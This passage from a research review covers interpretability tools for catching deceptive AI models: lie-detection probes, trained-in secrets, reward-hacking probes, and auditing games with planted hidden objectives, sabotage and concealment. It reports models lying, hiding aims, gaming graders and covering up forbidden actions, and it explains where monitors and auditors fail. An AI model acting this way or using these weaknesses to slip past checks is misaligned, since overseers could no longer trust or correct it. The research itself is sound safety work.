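Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. This design removes some of the difference between lies and texts about lying, because the statements are identical. But the instructions still contain the words "honest" and "deceptive", so the probe may partly learn the topic. It may also learn to detect pretending, which would help explain why such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

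Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in a set of role-playing scenarios, down from 96%. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 93% of the probe's alarms would be false.

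Natarajan and colleagues tested the original probe recipe on Gemma 2 9B with ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. It reached 0.984 where the model had been told outright to lie, but fell to 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set of known facts that the model misstated under pressure.

They then trained 2,000 probes in different ways. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer (2.7%) or of training statements (2.5%). The best all-round wording raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Using the best wording for each dataset, chosen from a list of wordings that targeted specific kinds of deception such as bluffing and concealment, raised it to 0.797. The researchers chose these wordings after seeing the results, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain. But their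 experiments on invented data suggest that matching the probe to a known type of deception helps.

For nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contained something that separated the answers, though it could have been a quirk of the dataset. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build probes for those. Their results fit the view that no single direction represents deception, or at least none that this method can find.

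### Lies that come from training

All of these lies were responses to a prompt. A more serious concern is a model that acquired a hidden aim in training and lies to protect it. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. By this standard, many existing test models may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just be repeating a learned response.

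Smith and colleagues raise the same problem for prompts, which can change what a model believes or lead it to play a character. Labels can also be wrong simply because the reference answers are wrong. One public dataset counts a model as lying if it gives a wrong answer under pressure to a question it otherwise gets right, so a supposed lie may be true if the reference answer is wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the reference answers, it disagreed with 34% of those in the examples labelled as lies.

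The researchers therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models whose written reasoning reveals what they believe. One version believes that the user is a woman. When it translates into French a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer and then denies knowing. On new kinds of tasks, the gender models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on their belief in 78% of cases, which suggests that they had learned more than a fixed response.

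Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe for each model and compared it with two other detectors. One asks the model "did you lie?" and probes its activations as it answers yes or no. The other ignores activations and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows median results:

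| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four, but the threshold set on ordinary responses no longer separated the two. This probe was also at chance when a prompt gave an ordinary Qwen model the same secret about the user's gender, so it seems to fail on this type of lie whether the secret is trained in or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training the secret into the model probably caused that probe's decline.

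A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. But the comparison favours it, because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other methods. On prompted lies, the researchers tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four detectors did better on the more capable ones.

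### Reward hacking and concealment

Cheating on a task is easier to define than deception because researchers can check how the model got its result. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. The rates are high partly because the definition is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution.

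The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. To interpret it, they looked at the web texts that activated it most, as a dashboard reader would. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. Another describes an AI that hid information in images to cheat at a mapping task. In this case, texts about cheating and acts of cheating do seem to share a direction. Unlike in the lying game, the researchers began with examples of the act and used texts only to interpret the direction.

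Goodfire's probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, and they generalise well beyond their training data. The top texts suggest that a probe might raise a false alarm when a model explains how other people cheat, since this could activate the same direction. False alarms matter less where cheating is common. If a probe catches 73.2% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 99% of its alarms would be correct when half of all runs involve cheating, compared with 7% when one run in 1,000 does.

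SAE features can also distinguish concealment from confession in a model trained to have a secret aim. An independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system and hide that it was doing so. The dataset had 3,573 prompts, each with one response that concealed the aim and one that admitted it. The researcher averaged each feature's activation over each response and found that 43 of the 65,536 features were more active on the concealing responses, by a strict statistical test.

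The effect disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. Both responses follow the same prompt, so including the prompt in the average dilutes the difference between them. Turn-averaged SAEs can hide a brief event in a similar way, and a monitor that averages over long transcripts could miss concealment for the same reason.

The features may also have detected evasive wording rather than concealment. One fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on replies that praise the question before avoiding it. The second feature also separated the responses in the original Llama model, which had no secret aim, though only about half as strongly. The model also read ready-made responses instead of writing its own, so the experiment doesn't show which features are active when the model decides to conceal something.

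### A misreported tool result

Deception features fired in an incident that Anthropic investigated before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model's instructions presented tool results as hidden from the user but told it to report them accurately.

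Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a case in which an initial analysis found active features for bugs and deception, so researchers investigated whether the model intended to mislead the user. An attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active there. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. When the model wrote its report, it attended to both, but its own earlier answer had the stronger influence.

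The features for deception and mistakes fired on tokens after the model wrote "491". The natural language autoencoder's explanations also referred to deception only at the misreported answer, not on the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy, and see no sign that it had planned to deceive. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which also suggests that it recognised the report as false.

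The timing alone would be weak evidence, because the deception features in the lying game were mostly inactive even when models had a clear reason to lie. The attribution graph is stronger evidence because it shows that the answer came from another source. It doesn't completely rule out a motive, since something could have made the model favour its own answer over the tool's. But a reader who saw that deception features were active, and didn't check when they became active or what produced the answer, could easily have mistaken the incident for a planned lie.

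## Do investigators find more hidden behaviour with these tools?

When Anthropic's researchers investigated the misreported tool result, they already had a suspicious transcript to explain. Someone checking a new model usually doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. Researchers study this situation with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to behave badly in some hidden way and investigators try to uncover the behaviour without being told what it is. A tool is useful in such a game if investigators succeed more often with it than without it.

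### A model that exploits its graders

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model's hidden objective is to please reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, even where the graders' preferences are mistaken. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These include a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so, so it knew the other five only from the documents.

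Anyone who asks the model for a few recipes may notice that it adds chocolate, but finding the single reason behind dozens of seemingly unrelated oddities is much harder. Three of the four teams found it, using techniques that included SAEs, trick prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not. The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

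Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI agents instead, with tools to chat with the model, inspect its internals and search its training data. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs and often stuck with an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective.

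But the SAE's usefulness depended on its training text. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without those documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. That would be little help in finding a motive that no document describes, or one that the model pieced together from many.

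### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the investigator had to establish in its report that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. According to Anthropic's announcement, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

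In a typical case where the NLA outperformed the SAE, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read the NLA's explanations throughout the response. Some explanations described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that clearly represented the bias, so the agent learned little from it that it couldn't see in the recipe. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, but it helped them connect a habit with its cause.

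A 12% win rate is low for a single attempt, but attempts are easy to repeat. If ten runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 72\%$, compared with at most 26% at a 3% win rate. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

The NLA also had two advantages that an investigator might lack. First, the researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Second, the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned from the Oxford documents. The NLA's own training text didn't include those documents, so it was drawing on knowledge already in its weights. This is still a fair use of the method, because an auditor of a real model could also start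 from a copy.

NLAs gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining text, because the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could also search the data from later training stages did worse, because they assumed the problem came from those stages and spent most of their time on that data. NLAs raised the win rate in that condition, but SAEs still didn't help reliably.

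### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single game can't show whether a tool works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the context, such as secret loyalty to a country or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

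For each behaviour, the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. Half of the models learned from 3,000 example conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers collected confessions and rewrote them as denials. Some models learned only from the denials, while others also learned to avoid the original confessions, which worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that training on both cut confessions from about 51% to 2% in the document-trained models, and from about 9% to 1% in the conversation-trained ones.

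The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 for each of the 56 models.

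Three of the tools changed how the agent prompted the model. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text with no chat format. Each also had an assisted version, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Another tool gave the agent 50 transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that puts models in difficult scenarios.

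| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The remaining tools read or changed activations. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The two best tools of this kind were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and steering the model in a direction derived from prompts that elicit confessions. Both were most useful on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

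On those models, the five tools that used activations averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average, and the other four must have averaged about 51%. But assisted text completion reached 86.6%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools that used activations averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone.

### Why prompting did best

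The table shows that the prompting tools worked better than chat only with the helper model, which supplied the variety and persistence that the agent lacked. The tools also suited the way the models being investigated were trained. In text completion, a model continues a document, and half of these models had learned their behaviour from documents, so the method could draw out something close to the training text.

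User sampling, in which the model writes a user's message, relied on a similar trace of training. The models that favoured people from Anthropic had been trained on material about them, so the user messages they wrote often introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. The agent introduced itself the same way, saw that the model praised it, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. It rarely found the behaviour through chat alone, and none of the tools that used activations helped.

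These advantages largely disappeared on models that were trained on conversations and trained more strongly against confessing. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, 9 of the 12 did worse than plain chat, and the average success rate was 22.2%. If real hidden behaviours are more like the ones in these models than the ones in the document-trained models, the benchmark's main lesson is that none of the tools helps much yet.

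SAEs had their best result on a document-trained model that argues against regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about particular laws, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an oracle, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and text completion. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used while designing the tools, so the results may somewhat overstate how well all of them work.

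### Evidence that goes unused

Before giving a tool to the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools passed this check but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have said anyway.

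Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of those runs, they used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never considered. This helped them find one behaviour, excessive deference to users, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

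Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One planted behaviour is to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The SAE produced a closely related feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but this label describes only the setting in which the model cheats. The agent still had to think of the cheating, and it asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. Better labels wouldn't necessarily have fixed this, because agents also misinterpreted summaries in plain English. Petri's summaries described a model whose enthusiasm grew over a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery.

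A stronger investigator might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was already far behind the best models by late 2026. An experiment with a human investigator supports this. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model without using the models' internals. Its overall reports and average scores flagged only one saboteur. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

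The automated auditor almost always described the sabotage correctly when it summarised single transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of these summaries. The game was easy in one respect, though, because the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in an earlier game with models that deliberately underperformed, investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify them.

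### Planted behaviour and ordinary training

When researchers plant a behaviour, they know the answer, so they can count successes and repeat the test with different tools. They can't do this with a behaviour that arises by itself, because they don't know what they have missed. If a tool can't find a planted behaviour in a fair test, researchers probably shouldn't rely on it to rule out unplanted ones.

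Success is harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An AI agent that compared activations before and after such training identified what the training was about much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. A behaviour that develops gradually over ordinary training may not leave such a concentrated trace. It may also not come from a single set of documents that a tool could recover, and recovering such documents accounts for much of the success in both the Oxford game and AuditBench.

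In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental ones. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to deny their planted behaviours, whereas a model may freely describe a bad behaviour it picked up by accident. The AuditBench models weren't trained to behave well when they detect signs of a test. Tools that read activations might have an advantage in auditing models that do, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

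Evidence from ordinary training consists mostly of single cases. NLAs helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. In another case, the model's working on a maths problem gave 24, but it kept answering 48 and seemed increasingly frustrated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers, and the NLA's explanations helped them trace the behaviour to the training data. Both cases show that the tools can help explain odd behaviour researchers have already seen, but not how often they would find a problem that nobody had noticed.

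### What the laboratories now prioritise

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given SAEs a lower priority after its probes did better without them. In December 2025 the team announced a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). It wants to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. The team still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but advises setting a time limit and then checking the result on a proxy task.

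*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the pragmatic approach, because simple steering had worked better there than complex methods. AuditBench, published a few months later, gives this approach some support. A researcher who checked only whether an SAE had relevant features would have rated it more highly than one who counted the behaviours found with it.

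Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

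Lindsey's reasons differ from Google DeepMind's emphasis on simple methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time. If written reasoning becomes less informative, investigators could come to need tools that now do worse than prompting.

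Critics of the pragmatic turn object to how it selects research. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability takes extra work but is judged on the same measures as methods that ignore a model's internals. The research that survives is then whatever scores well, which may not be what produces understanding. On this view, NLAs fail because their explanations can't be traced and may be invented. The wins in the Oxford game suggest that this view understates their usefulness.

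The argument for keeping catalogues of features is that they can help researchers discover behaviour they didn't think to look for. In Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, researchers found signs of evaluation awareness by ranking the features that had grown most during training, without first choosing a concept to look for. AuditBench didn't test this use. Its SAE tool listed the features most active on 50 general prompts, but didn't compare them with those of the original Llama model, so its poor results for SAEs are weak evidence against using SAEs to compare two versions of a model.

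Cammarata still hopes to understand whole networks, but by studying their neurons directly instead of through a learned dictionary, using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work there, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026).
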